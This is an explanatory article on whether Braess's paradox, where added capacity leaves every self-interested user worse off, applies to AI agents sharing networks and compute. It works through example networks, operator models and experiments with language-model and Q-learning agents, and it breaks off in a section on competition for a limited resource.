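# Does Braess's paradox apply to AI agents sharing compute, networks and markets?

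## How an added route can make every user worse off

Braess's paradox is that adding a route to a congested network can lengthen every user's trip when each user chooses the route that is best for itself. Dietrich Braess published the result in 1968, in a paper on road planning that appeared in English as Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005), *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*. His example has four junctions and a fixed flow of six units of traffic. Every trip takes 83 units of time before a fifth road opens and 92 afterwards, although the drivers and the four older roads are the same. In a short note on his university web page, *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, Braess remarks that this is counterintuitive rather than a real paradox. The mathematical reason is that the state in which self-interested choices settle can differ from the best state available. He adds that the same thing may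 happen in computer networks.

Computer scientists took up that possibility in the 1990s. In *Dilemmas in Computational Societies*, Glance and Hogg (1995) used Braess's paradox to show that adding resources can lower the overall performance of a large population of software agents, programs that decide for themselves how to use shared machines and network links. They illustrated this with a simulated population of agents and with a genetic algorithm, a search method that breeds better strategies over many generations. In a companion paper, *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems*, Hogg (1995) argued that such dilemmas can appear even when a designer gives the whole system a single goal, because each agent acts on limited information. In *Collective Intelligence and Braess' Paradox*, Tumer and Wolpert (2000) simulated a network in which each agent sent all its traffic down the path that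 was best for that traffic, and found that new capacity could reduce total throughput. These results concern the system as a whole, and its performance can fall without every user being worse off.

The same question now arises for AI agents, programs that use AI models to pick tools, servers or trades for someone. To answer it, we need to know what the paradox requires, which we can work out from a small network.

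### Eighteen agents and a bridge

In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had language models play a routing game taken from a laboratory experiment with human subjects. Eighteen agents each travel from O to D through either L or R. On the links from O to L and from R to D, each agent's cost is 10 times the number of agents using the link, so nine agents on one of these links have a cost of 90 each. The links from L to D and from O to R cost each agent 210, however many agents use them.

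A congestion cost is a delay or price that rises with the number of users, like the one on O-L. Here each agent's total cost is 210 plus 10 times the number of agents on its route. The agents settle with nine on each route, at a cost of 300 each. An agent that switched would be the tenth on the other route, and its cost would rise to 310. The split is therefore an equilibrium, a state in which no decision-maker can lower its own cost by changing only its own choice.

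Now someone adds a free bridge from L to R, so an agent can go O-L-R-D and skip both flat links. The first agent to leave the L route for the bridge still has a cost of 90 on O-L, plus 100 on R-D, where it is the tenth agent. Its total cost drops from 300 to 190. The cost to each of the nine agents on the R route rises by 10. At this point the bridge still lowers the total cost for the group, because the switcher saves 110 and the others lose only 90 combined.

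Every agent still has an incentive to switch to the bridge, whatever the others do. R-D costs at most 180, even with all eighteen agents on it, while the flat link it replaces costs 210. Likewise, O-L costs at most 180, while O-R costs 210. Once only one agent remains on the L route, its cost is 390. Switching saves it 30, so it switches, even though this adds 10 to the cost of each of the other seventeen. All eighteen agents now cross the bridge, and each has a cost of 180 on O-L and 180 on R-D, or 360 in total.

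An agent gains nothing by returning to its old route alone, since it would then pay 390. If all eighteen went back together, each would pay 300 again, but no agent can make that happen by itself. Goodyear and colleagues liken this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if both betray than if neither does.

The loss depends on agents choosing their routes separately. *The Braess Paradox* (Nagurney and Nagurney, 2020) points out that a central controller assigning every route to minimise total cost could leave a harmful link empty. An operator that directs only some of the agents is an intermediate case. The paper also describes tolls that lead drivers to the same result without central control. On Braess's original roads, the tolls are 30 on each of the two roads where congestion builds fastest and 3 on each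 of the other two older roads. With three units of traffic on each older route, those routes cost 116 including tolls and the new one would cost 130, so nobody takes it. Each toll equals the delay that a driver imposes on the others, which is the part of the cost that the eighteen agents ignore.

### The range of demand that produces the harm

The result holds for eighteen agents but not for every number. The range is easier to find if we treat agents as divisible, like a fluid. The theory usually makes this simplification by assuming nonatomic users, who are so numerous and so small that no single one affects the congestion. In that setting, routes are in equilibrium when all those in use take the same time and no unused route is faster.

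Let *n* be the number of agents. Without the bridge, half take each route and everyone pays 210 + 5*n*. With the bridge, everyone crosses it as long as R-D costs no more than the flat 210, which holds for up to 21 agents, and everyone pays 20*n*. The two costs are equal at *n* = 14, and below that the bridge helps because agents can avoid the expensive flat-cost links by using links that carry little traffic.

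With more than 21 agents, some return to the old routes until O-L and R-D carry exactly 21 each, and every route then costs 420. An agent on the bridge uses both of those links, while an agent on an old route uses only one, so the number on the bridge falls as the total *n* grows, and equals 42 − *n*. With 42 or more agents, the bridge is empty and makes no difference to anyone.

| Agents | Cost to each without the bridge | Cost to each with the bridge | Agents on the bridge |
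|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 260 | 200 | 10 |
| 14 | 280 | 280 | 14 |
| 18 | 300 | 360 | 18 |
| 21 | 315 | 420 | 21 |
| 30 | 360 | 420 | 12 |
| 42 | 420 | 420 | 0 |
| 50 | 460 | 460 | 0 |

So the bridge does harm only with more than 14 and fewer than 42 agents, though the upper limit is slightly inexact because whole agents can produce ties between routes there. The harm peaks at 21 agents, where the bridge raises everyone's cost by a third. No added link can raise it by more when costs increase linearly with use. *Network Topology and the Efficiency of Equilibrium* (Milchtaich, 2006) cites a general bound that, with linear costs, the equilibrium cost is at most 4/3 of the lowest average cost that any assignment of routes could achieve. Milchtaich reports no such limit for cost curves in general. This matters for computing because queueing delay rises much faster than linearly as a server fills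 up.

Braess's own network behaves the same way. Braess and colleagues calculate that at a flow of 2 all drivers take the new road and gain from it, at 6 they lose, and at 20 nobody uses it. Pas and Principio (1997), in *Braess' paradox*, proved that for this layout the new road does harm only within an intermediate range of demand, whose limits depend on the link costs. Nagurney and Nagurney report that with Braess's numbers the range is 2.58 to 8.89.

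Nagurney (2010), in *The negation of the Braess paradox as demand increases*, proved that the paradox disappears at high enough demand in any network where it occurs, whatever the layout. Her proof starts from the equilibrium conditions, under which all routes in use have the same travel time and their flows add up to total demand. These conditions determine how every flow changes as demand grows. While the paradox is occurring, flow on the added route falls as demand rises, so a large enough increase empties it. On Braess's roads, the added route carries 2 units at a demand of 6 and loses 9/13 of a unit for each extra unit of demand, so it is empty at a demand of 8 8/9.

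The proof assumes that there is a single origin and destination, that every route is initially in use, and that costs rise with flow on every link. It doesn't cover the eighteen-agent network, which has links with flat costs, though the arithmetic there gives the same result. Heavy demand ends the paradox because the old routes have become as bad as the new one. Nagurney describes this effect as a possible "wisdom of crowds", which seems generous because each agent's cost is 420 with 42 agents, far more than the 360 with eighteen agents and the bridge.

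### When users can stay away

So far, the number of users has been fixed. A common objection is that real demand is elastic, meaning that it falls when trips get worse and grows when they improve. If the bridge makes the trip worse, some agents will stay away, and the harm may disappear.

The harm shrinks but doesn't disappear when agents can choose not to travel. Suppose fewer agents travel as the cost rises, so that *n* agents travel when the cost is 660 − 20*n*. Without the bridge, eighteen agents travel at a cost of 300 each, as before. With the bridge, the number drops to 16.5 and the cost rises to 330 each, an increase of 30 instead of the 60 when no one could leave. The agents who left are also worse off, because the trip was worth more than 300 to them and they used to make it for 300.

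In *Braess's Paradox Implies Reduced Demand*, Levinson (2026) ran this comparison on Braess's original network. In his main case, the added link raises the cost from 70.14 to 80.00 and cuts demand from 3.66 to 3.33. If demand had stayed at 3.66, the cost would have risen to about 86.4, so elastic demand prevented about 39% of the increase. He then varied the height and slope of the demand curve over 143 combinations. The added link raised the cost and cut demand in 97 of them (about 68%), and demand grew in the other 46. That share depends on the range of curves Levinson chose, so it is weak evidence of how often the paradox would occur elsewhere.

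If a new link would raise the cost at the level of demand that existed before it opened, some users will leave, but the cost must still settle above its old level. Otherwise, those users would have had no reason to leave. The paradox therefore doesn't require fixed demand, only that demand before the addition lies inside the harmful band.

### Which networks are immune

Whether the paradox can occur also depends on the shape of the network. Milchtaich showed that, among networks with one origin and one destination, only series-parallel networks rule it out whatever the delays on their links. These are networks that can be built from single links by joining pieces end to end or side by side. Every other network contains the four-junction layout with a bridge, and will produce the paradox for some set of link delays.

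Suppose every job passes through two stages of processing and can use any server at each stage. That network is series-parallel, so adding another server to either stage can't make everyone worse off. Now suppose there are two separate pipelines. One starts with a pooled service that slows down under load and ends with a reserved service of fixed speed, and the other has them in the opposite order. Letting jobs cross from one pipeline to the other between stages adds the bridge. An engineer could easily see this change as simply making the system more flexible.

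A network with the wrong shape can have the paradox but does not always have it, and the eighteen-agent network avoids it with ten agents or with fifty. The right shape prevents the paradox under Milchtaich's theorem, but the theorem assumes that all users are identical. He illustrates this limit with a seaside town whose visitors spend Saturday and Sunday at the beach, choosing each day between the nearer North Beach and the roomier South Beach. All of them go north on both days, and each bears a cost of 4. If a heavy fee kept half of them away from the North Beach on Saturday and the other half away on Sunday, everyone's cost would fall to 3½. Lifting those fees would therefore give every visitor more choice and leave every visitor worse off, even though the network is series-parallel. When users differ, immunity requires a stricter condition, which is that each route must include at least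 one link that belongs to no other route, as in a plain list of alternatives.

In *Matroids are Immune to Braess Paradox*, Fujishige, Goemans and colleagues (2017) let each user choose any permitted bundle of resources instead of a route. They treat adding a resource as lowering its cost from infinity to a finite level. They prove that lowering cost curves never raises the cost of any resource, whatever the curves, exactly when each group's permitted bundles form a matroid (setting aside bundles with superfluous items). The result depends on the matroid's exchange property, which means that if an item is dropped from one permitted bundle, any other permitted bundle contains an item that can replace it and leave a permitted bundle.

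The simplest case is a set of queues from which each user picks one, possibly with a different list for each type of user. When a new queue opens, some users move to it, the old queues get shorter, and nobody loses. But a user of the bridge adds to the load on O-L and R-D, which other agents need. An arrangement can also be immune when users need several resources at once. In another of the paper's examples, each user needs several different data centres, one for each area it serves, and can choose each from a set of candidates. The risk comes from bundles in which taking one resource determines which others the user must take, as taking O-L does.

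A network can fall outside the theorem without making every user worse off. Two separate routes with no bridge between them fail the exchange condition, because half of one route doesn't connect to half of the other. Speeding up one link can then increase congestion on the next, but under Milchtaich's result identical users don't lose overall. Both results assume nonatomic users. The paradox can occur without that assumption, as the example with eighteen whole agents shows, but the guarantees of immunity depend on it and don't automatically carry over to a system with a few large users.

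### A test for other cases

A case counts as Braess's paradox if someone added an option or some capacity, each party then responded in its own interest, and every party ended up worse off than before. Current congestion alone is not enough evidence, because the comparison is between the equilibria with and without the addition.

The last condition is hard to establish on city streets. Nagurney and Nagurney list several cases in which closing a road seemed to improve traffic, including 42nd Street in New York on Earth Day in 1990 and a main tunnel in Seoul in 1999. Many of these accounts come from the popular press, and Nagurney and Nagurney note how difficult it is to control demand and measure travel times on real roads. Levinson's result suggests that if a closure reversed the paradox and nothing else changed, trips should have become both faster and more numerous. Faster traffic with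 fewer trips would suggest that something else changed, such as drivers staying at home that day.

Overload, which is demand above capacity, fails the first condition of the test because it harms users whether or not anyone added an option. Removing an option usually makes it worse. The closest case in the eighteen-agent network would be to raise the number of agents to sixty, where each agent's total would be 510 with or without the bridge.

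Overuse of a common resource is more closely related to Braess's paradox, because both arise when users ignore the harm they cause others. But overuse doesn't require an added option. In the beach example, identical visitors crowd onto the North Beach and each bears a cost of 4 when 3½ is possible, although nobody has added a beach. Milchtaich shows that entry fees can't make all the visitors better off if everyone faces the same fees, even if those fees differ by beach and day. In Braess's paradox, removing the added link makes every user better off.

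In a self-reinforcing crash, sales push a price down and the lower price sets off more sales. The damage happens before the market reaches any equilibrium, and the crash can start without a new option being added. Not everyone loses, because those who buy near the bottom can profit.

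## What changes when a few operators control the agents

Most of the theory behind Braess's paradox assumes nonatomic users, each too small to noticeably affect congestion, and AI agents often don't fit that description. One company may run thousands of agents, and a shared computing cluster may have only a handful of such companies as customers. Each company is an operator, meaning that it decides for all its agents and considers the total effect on them. A single operator running everything avoids the paradox because it accounts for the congestion its agents cause one another, but the paradox can occur with as few as two operators.

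### Dividing eighteen agents among operators

We can check this on the eighteen-agent network, where O-L and R-D become congested and the other two original links have a fixed cost of 210. Suppose *K* operators each control an equal share of the agents, minimise their group's total cost and can split the group fractionally across routes. We calculated the figures below from the link costs and did not test them in an experiment.

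An operator that puts one more agent on O-L avoids the flat cost of 210 for that agent. But the agent incurs a cost of 10 times the load on O-L and adds 10 to the cost of each of the operator's other agents there. The operator stops adding agents when these added costs total 210. With *K* equal operators, each ends up with 21/(*K* + 1) agents on O-L, or its whole group if the group is smaller than that. The same holds for R-D.

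| Operators | Load on each congested link | Agents on the bridge | Average cost with the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 3 | 297.5 |
| 2 | 14 | 10 | 311.1 |
| 3 | 15.75 | 13.5 | 328.1 |
| 4 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 341.6 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 17 | 351.9 |
| 6 or more | 18 | 18 | 360 |

Without the bridge, the average is 300 however many operators there are. A single operator therefore gains a little from the bridge, but two operators already lose. When there are two, each sends five of its nine agents over the bridge and two along each old route. Putting another agent on O-L would add about 140 to its operator's total for the agent itself and 70 for the operator's seven other agents it slows down, which is no less than the flat link would add. It would also add 70 to the other operator's total, but neither operator considers the delay it causes the other. Each ends up with a total of 2,800, compared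 with 2,700 before the bridge opened.

These figures are averages, and costs vary among agents in the same group. Under a single operator, the three agents on the bridge have a cost of 210 each and the other fifteen have a cost of 315 each, so most agents are worse off than before even though the operator has gained. Whether the paradox occurs depends on the operators' costs, because the operators make the decisions.

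Having fewer operators also narrows the range of demand in which the bridge does harm. That range is 14 to 42 agents when agents choose individually, 14 to 31.5 with three operators, and 14 to 28 with two. The lower limit stays the same, so large operators avoid the harm only when demand is fairly heavy.

The steady rise in the table follows a general rule. *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks* (Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses, 2009) studies identical operators that share one origin and one destination. It proves that dividing the same traffic among more operators never lowers the total equilibrium cost, and that this cost never exceeds the level nonatomic users would reach. The result covers any layout, as long as link costs rise with use at a constant or increasing rate. It caps the harm large operators can do at the cost with nonatomic users, which already includes the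 full effect of the paradox.

Operators that differ from each other can end up with higher costs than if their users had each chosen for themselves. In an example from Cominetti and colleagues, two groups with one unit of traffic each share a link whose cost equals its load. Members of the first group choose for themselves and have a detour that costs 1.9. A single operator controls the second group, whose detour costs 2.8. The operator sends a tenth of its traffic on the detour to relieve the shared link, but members of the first group move onto the link until its cost is back to 1.9. The operator's average cost is then 1.99. If the members of its group had chosen for themselves, they would all have stayed on the shared link at a cost of 1.9.

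### Two computer sites and a link between them

In that example, central control hurts the controlled group without anyone adding a link. In another model, an added link hurts everyone, but only because the users are large. *Models of Paradoxical Coincident Cost Degradation in Noncooperative Networks* (Kameda, 2013) describes two identical computer sites, each with its own operator. Each site receives *f* jobs per unit of time and can process *m*. Jobs arrive at random and queue, so a job spends an average of 1/(*m* − *f*) at its site. A new link then lets each operator forward jobs to the other site, with a delay of *t* for each job sent.

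An operator can gain by forwarding jobs even when both queues are equally long. Suppose that *m* = 2, *f* = 1 and *t* = 0.5, so the average time is 1 before the link opens. A forwarded job spends an extra 0.5 in transit but shortens the home queue, which saves the operator's remaining jobs a total of 1. The other operator's jobs are delayed by the same total. That operator has the same incentive and sends jobs the other way.

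The operators stop gaining from forwarding once each sends away a quarter of its jobs. At that point, one more transfer would save 0.75 for the three quarters still at home and would add 0.25 for the operator's jobs in the other queue and 0.5 for the transit. The two flows cancel out, so both queues are as long as they were at the start, but a quarter of the jobs now have a transit delay of 0.5. This raises the average time at both sites from 1 to 1.125.

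In general, the operators forward jobs whenever *t* is below *f*/(*m* − *f*)². Each then forwards ½[*f* − *t*(*m* − *f*)²] jobs per unit of time, and the average time rises by *t* multiplied by the share of jobs forwarded.

A single operator running both sites would never use the link, because moving jobs between equal queues only adds delay. Nonatomic jobs, each choosing for itself, would not use it either, because a job would take a time of 1 at home and 1.5 at the other site. *Paradoxes in distributed decisions on optimal load balancing* (2002), an earlier paper on the same kind of system, shows that the harm shrinks as decisions become more widely dispersed and disappears in the limit. In this system the harm arises only when each decision-maker is large enough to shorten its own queue, so control by a few operators can make the paradox possible, contrary to the objection that AI agents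 are too centrally run for it.

Kameda's result, in which two identical operators do worse than nonatomic users, is consistent with the ceiling that Cominetti and colleagues proved. The proof requires all operators to share an origin, while each of Kameda's operators has jobs arriving at its own site. Data centres that belong to different companies look more like Kameda's sites, and customers of one shared cluster look more like the operators in the proof.

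Kameda also shows that the relative harm grows without limit as arrivals approach capacity. At the worst value of *t*, the link raises the average time by a fraction *f*/(8(*m* − *f*)). With *m* = 1.1, *f* = 1 and *t* = 50, the link raises it from 10 to 22.5. By comparison, he reports that a bridge in the four-junction network can never double the average time for nonatomic users.

The slowdown has no limit, but a large one requires a very slow link. Each operator forwards less than half of its jobs, so the average time can't rise by more than half of *t*. For the link to double the average time, its delay must be more than twice as long as the time a job spends at home. In the example with 22.5, the delay is five times as long. If we keep *m* = 1.1 but cut the delay to 1, the average time rises only from 10 to about 10.5. The worst case also stayed finite when Kameda ran numerical experiments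 in which the link itself became congested.

The model also leaves out the main benefit of connecting two computers, which is that one can forward jobs when the other is idle. Its operators can only choose a fixed rate of forwarding. A real scheduler with access to both queues would often save time by using the link, and this saving could outweigh the loss.

Kameda and his co-authors call the effect "Braess-like". It meets the definition of the paradox because adding the link leaves both operators worse off, but it doesn't require a bridge between two routes or a job that passes through two congested resources. Kameda wrote in 2013 that nobody seemed to have reported a large loss of this kind, although many independent providers already shared the internet. He expected the risk to grow as organisations tried harder to lower costs and shared larger networks. The result shows that two well-run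 schedulers could harm each other, but there is still no known case of serious damage.

### Changing what the agents aim for

A designer who controls all the agents can remove the paradox by changing their goals. Tumer and Wolpert tested this in *Collective Intelligence and Braess' Paradox*, with routers as the agents. In the conventional version, the routers had recent load data for the whole network but optimized only for their own traffic, and the paradox occurred.

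Tumer and Wolpert built a different reward by taking the total delay of all traffic in the network and subtracting what it would have been without the traffic bound for the agent's destination. The difference includes the delay that this traffic imposes on everyone else, so an agent can improve its own score only by improving the whole system. Like a toll, the reward makes agents account for the delay they cause others, but it does so without charging them.

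The agents learned from experience which choices gave good rewards, using a crude method that looked up the most similar past situation. They still almost always avoided the paradox, and on Braess's network they learned to ignore the new link. In some simulated networks, the cost per packet was up to 23% higher with conventional routing. When the extra link was absent, the learning agents did slightly worse than conventional routers because their estimates were imprecise.

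Google has tried a modest version of this with real traffic in ten large US cities. Arora and Kreidieh (2026) describe the trial in *The power of collaboration*, and they and their co-authors published it in *Nature Cities* as *Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions*. In each city, the team chose about 100 often-congested stretches of road. Google Maps then added a penalty to these stretches when it calculated routes, and sent drivers another way if a route with a similar travel time existed. Over six months, the team alternated between days with the changed routing and days with the normal routing.

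The change affected under 2% of observed trips. Speeds rose by a median of about 2% on the chosen stretches. Across all the roads that gained or lost traffic, they rose by about 0.35%, or 0.5% at peak hours. Drivers who didn't use the app also benefited. Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), quoting the news site SFGate, reports that travel times fell by 0.7%. It also reports that speeds rose by about 4.6% in places such as Los Angeles, where the team targeted highways.

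The trial is good evidence that routing each car separately leaves some avoidable congestion, and that a company with enough users can reduce it without directing everyone. It did not test Braess's paradox, because nobody opened or closed a road. The gains were small, partly by design. Alexandre Bayen, a co-author, told SFGate that a larger improvement would attract more drivers until the benefit disappeared, so the team "only operated at the margin".

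### Copies of one model are still separate decision-makers

Before the trial, many cars in those cities were already following directions from the same program, but their routes were not coordinated. Arora and Kreidieh note that all the leading navigation products route vehicles individually and that none yet optimises the whole system. Shared software can even concentrate traffic. The simulation study *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024) found that when many drivers follow navigation services, their cars use fewer different roads.

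The same distinction applies to AI agents that run on one model. Suppose all eighteen agents are copies of the same model, each working for a different customer who wants the fastest result. Each copy minimises its own customer's cost without counting the delay it causes the other seventeen. The paradox then involves eighteen decision-makers, and all of them cross the bridge. The routers in Tumer and Wolpert's conventional version also shared one algorithm, and the paradox still occurred. Eighteen different models would count as one decision-maker if one firm ran them all to minimise its total cost.

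Another objection is that a copy might realise that the others will reason exactly as it does, and so reject the bridge, because if it crosses, everyone will. But identical reasoning is not enough to reach the old cost of 300. If all eighteen copies choose the L route, each has a cost of 390, which is worse than the 360 with everyone on the bridge. They need some way to split between the two old routes. If each flips a coin to choose one, the expected cost is 305.

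That would be a large improvement, but each customer would have a reason to undermine it. If seventeen copies flip coins and one crosses the bridge, that one has an expected cost of only 190. A customer who could tell an agent to serve only that customer would be tempted to do so, and the copies would then no longer reason alike. In theory, sharing a model doesn't by itself merge the agents' interests, but experiments are needed to show how language models actually behave in this position.

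The company that supplies the model could become a single operator by instructing every copy to minimise the total cost across customers. Some customers would then get slower service than they could get on their own, as the fifteen agents on the old routes do when there is a single operator. If a second company did the same for its own customers on the same network, the average cost would rise back above 300.

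### What a binding agreement would change

Two operators with nine agents each could agree to leave the bridge empty, which would bring both back to an average of 300. If one operator then broke the agreement while the other kept it, the first would lower its own average to 268.75 and raise the other's to 337.5. Once both responded to each other, they would return to 311.1. The agreement therefore has to be binding, meaning that an operator either cannot break it or would lose more than it gained by doing so. The gain summed over an operator's nine agents is about 281, so a penalty above that would be enough.

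An agreement between the two operators can do better than closing the bridge. If they acted as one, they would send a total of three agents across it and lower the average to 297.5. The network's owner could get the same routing with tolls. Cominetti and colleagues show that identical operators need a lower toll than nonatomic users, because each operator already counts part of the delay it causes. With two operators, the toll is half as high, or 52.5 on each congested link in this network. But the operators would then pay an average of 358.75 including tolls, so they benefit only if the owner returns most of the toll money in a way that doesn't depend on their routes.

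Agreements that leave some users out are harder to sustain. *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games* (Wan, 2012) covers users who choose among parallel routes, some of whom form coalitions that each minimise their members' total cost. Wan proved that coalitions lower the cost for everyone, including users outside them. However, the outsiders have lower costs than the members of any coalition, and members of a small coalition have lower costs than members of a larger one.

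The eighteen-agent network with the bridge has the same difficulty as parallel routes, although parallel routes are immune to the paradox for nonatomic users. If twelve agents join under one operator and six choose for themselves, the members' average delay is 326.25 and the outsiders' is 270. Both are below the 360 that every agent faced when all eighteen chose separately. But a member that left would face a delay of only 280, so the group would tend to break up unless its members were bound to stay. With this split, the bridge is also no longer a case of the paradox, because the six outsiders are better off than they were without it.

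Goodwill between operators is less effective than an agreement. In *From Altruism to Non-Cooperation in Routing Games*, Azad, Altman and El-Azouzi (2008) ran numerical examples in which each operator gave some weight to the other's interests. Added links could still leave both worse off, although some of these examples also had a second equilibrium in which nobody used the new links and nobody was worse off. In Kameda's two-site example, with *m* = 2, *f* = 1 and *t* = 0.5, forwarding the first job cuts an operator's own time by 0.5 after the transit delay and adds 1 to the other's. Each operator would leave the link unused only if it valued the other's time at least half as much as its own.

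## How AI agents behave when they share routes and resources

In theory, eighteen self-interested agents will all cross the bridge, and each will have a travel cost of 360 instead of the 300 it would have without the bridge. Goodyear and colleagues tested whether language models do this. They had eighteen copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, choose routes for 40 rounds, in some runs with the bridge and in others without it. They adapted the instructions from an experiment published in 2009 by Amnon Rapoport and colleagues, in which eighteen people played the same game. Each agent received 400 points per round, minus its travel cost, and its goal was to keep as many as it could.

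A language model doesn't retain information between calls, so every prompt had to describe the rounds played so far. Goodyear and colleagues varied this description in three ways and tested all eight combinations. The prompt contained either a full transcript, including the agent's own earlier reasoning, or a short summary. It listed either everyone's routes or only the agent's own. It gave either the agent's payoff or its regret, which is how many more points the agent would have kept on the best route, given what the others did. The table shows the average number of agents on the bridge.

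| What the agent saw about past rounds | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's routes, own payoff | 4.74 | 10.88 |
| Own routes only, own payoff | 8.25 | 15.90 |
| Everyone's routes, own regret | 9.90 | 17.36 |
| Own routes only, own regret | 17.52 | 17.71 |

The average among Rapoport's human subjects was 14.82. Summaries, regret and leaving out the other agents' routes each led more agents to take the bridge, regardless of the other two settings.

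An agent that crosses the bridge always has a regret of zero, because crossing is never worse than taking an old route. Regret takes the other agents' choices as given, so it stays at zero even when all eighteen cross and each keeps fewer points than it would without the bridge. Agents that saw payoffs instead of regret tended to worry about congestion, and some looked for a quieter route.

The agents that stayed off the bridge don't seem to have been cooperating. Agents with full transcripts often reacted only to the previous round, and Goodyear and colleagues found mistakes in their written reasoning. One agent predicted that many others would leave a crowded route for a second one, then moved to that second route itself. In the setting where the fewest agents used the bridge, the three routes averaged 6.4, 6.9 and 4.7 agents, not far from the six each that random choice would produce.

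This kind of herding raises the average cost even without the bridge. With full transcripts, only about 15% of the agents were on the less crowded of the two old routes in a typical round, compared with about 40% with summaries. A split of three and fifteen has an average cost of 340, while a split of seven and eleven has an average cost of about 304. The average number on each route was close to nine in both cases because the crowd kept switching routes, so these averages are a poor guide to the agents' costs.

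Goodyear and colleagues report that agents given summaries earned much higher payoffs without the bridge and generally lower payoffs with it. The bridge therefore generally did more harm to the agents that played closer to equilibrium. The skill that helped them split evenly between two routes also led them to take the bridge.

The results for agents that saw summaries of their own routes and regret meet the three-part test for Braess's paradox. The bridge was the only addition, each agent was trying to maximise its own payoff, and costs must have stayed close to 360 because an average of 17.71 of the eighteen agents used the bridge. The paradox is less certain for agents that herd, because all eighteen would do better using the bridge than crowding onto one old route.

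Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models. A model that reasons better would probably cross the bridge more reliably, because the instructions give enough information to work out that crossing is never the worse choice. That would make the paradox more likely in this network.

### Agents that learn by trial

GPT-4o could read a description of the network and its costs. Simpler agents must learn the best route from the results of their own trips. In Q-learning, a common method, an agent keeps an estimate of each route's value. It usually takes the route with the best estimate and occasionally picks one at random. After each trip, it moves its estimate for that route a fraction of the way towards the latest result. This fraction is called the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, an estimate takes about ten trips to catch up with a change.

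Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025), in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, simulated Q-learning agents on a Braess network. Each agent's travel time is 1.5 if they split evenly between the two original routes, and 2 if they all use the link added between them, which is the equilibrium. Some populations settled at 2. Others went through cycles in which travel time dropped suddenly towards 1.5 and then gradually climbed back. Carissimo had earlier found cycles among 100 agents that kept making a small, constant share of their choices at random.

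The cycles arise because the agents have outdated information. An agent that gets results only for the route it takes doesn't notice when the other routes change. As more agents use the crossing, it slows down until the old routes look better, partly because the agents remember them from when they were faster. If many agents switch back at about the same time, the old routes do get faster. The crossing then becomes attractive again, and the agents gradually return to it.

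Carissimo and colleagues also let agents learn about routes they hadn't taken, at a separate rate. Travel times fell below the equilibrium level when agents learned quickly from their own trips and slowly about other routes. Agents reached the equilibrium when they learned slowly from their own trips and faster about other routes.

Cycling reduces the harm done by the crossing but can't make the crossing beneficial. If a share *c* of the agents cross and the rest split evenly, the average travel time is 1.5 + *c*²/2. It is 2 when all the agents cross and 1.625 when half do, so three quarters of the harm is gone. The average can't fall below 1.5, the travel time when the crossing is closed and the agents split evenly.

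The network also makes cycles easier to start. When everyone crosses the bridge, the old routes total 2 as well, so an agent loses nothing by trying one. In the eighteen-agent network, an agent that leaves the bridge while the others stay loses 30, so cycles would probably be weaker there.

Even where cycles help, the agents' designers face much the same dilemma as the agents on the network, because each has a reason to choose settings that undermine the cycles. An agent does better than the rest if it learns more slowly from its own trips and faster about the other routes. Carissimo and colleagues found that when each designer chooses the best settings for its own agent, the designers end up with different settings and the agents do little or no better than they would at equilibrium.

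A recommendation system may be able to prevent this without tolls or direct control. In *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025) simulated a system that sends each Q-learning agent a signal before it chooses a route. The agent learns a separate set of route values for each signal. The system can predict which route the agent would take after each signal, so it sends the signal that leads to the intended route. This reliably moved the agents towards the best split, even when there were many of them, and having more signals gave the system more influence.

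That success depends on the agents learning imperfectly. When nonatomic users know how long each route takes, a recommendation doesn't change the equilibrium, because each user still takes the fastest route. The system also needs a detailed model of how every agent makes decisions. A company might have such a model for its own agents, but getting one for a competitor's agents would be harder.

Agents also differ in how quickly they adapt to a new link. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) studies a Braess network with 100 agents at each of two starting points. In equilibrium, an added link raises the total cost from 300 to 400, a third more for everyone. But the paper's simulations of network expansions with Q-learning agents showed that fast learners can benefit from new routes before others adapt. A link could therefore fail to meet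 the test for Braess's paradox at first, because some agents gain from it, but meet it once everyone has adjusted.

Michailidis and colleagues also modelled part of the Amsterdam metro and found that the new North–South line lowered the total equilibrium cost from 9,700 to 7,349.

### Competing for one limited resource

In other experiments, AI agents did badly with a shared resource even though nobody had added a route. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), groups of three or four language models decided in each round whether to request one unit of a resource, with only one or two units available. Models that requested a unit scored +1 if total demand stayed within capacity and −1 if it didn't. These scores were reversed for models that held back.

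Mori and Johnson compared the models with agents that make requests at random, each with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. With these random agents, demand exceeds capacity in 25.9% of rounds with three agents and one unit, and in 31.25% with four agents and two units. The language models did much worse. Demand exceeded capacity in 53.8% of rounds for a group of smaller models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and in 72.5% for larger ones, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

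Mori and Johnson's explanation is that agents reasoning similarly about the same recent history tend to act together. Coin flips are independent, so they rarely all come up the same way. But Mori and Johnson caution that other settings also varied between their runs, which weakens the comparison between small and large models.

The comparison with coin-flipping is also a little unfair, because the scoring gives agents a reason to make more requests than the coin does. With three agents and one unit, if the other two follow the coin, a request succeeds with probability 4/9 and holding back succeeds with probability 1/9, so an agent that wants points should request the unit. In an equilibrium where all three agents use the same probability, each makes a request half the time, and overload occurs in 50% of rounds. With four agents and two units, the figure is about 57%. The smaller models' result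 is therefore roughly what we would expect from self-interested agents. The larger models' result is well above that, so they seem to have had trouble coordinating.

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) describes a similar game with seven agents and capacities from one to six. Johnson used very small language models, with 124 million to 410 million parameters, that could run inside a car or a medical device. Each model predicted the next demand figure from recent ones, and a separate program turned the prediction into a probability of requesting access. In the more elaborate versions, agents learned whether to follow their model's prediction or do the opposite. In the most elaborate version, they also formed groups with similar habits.

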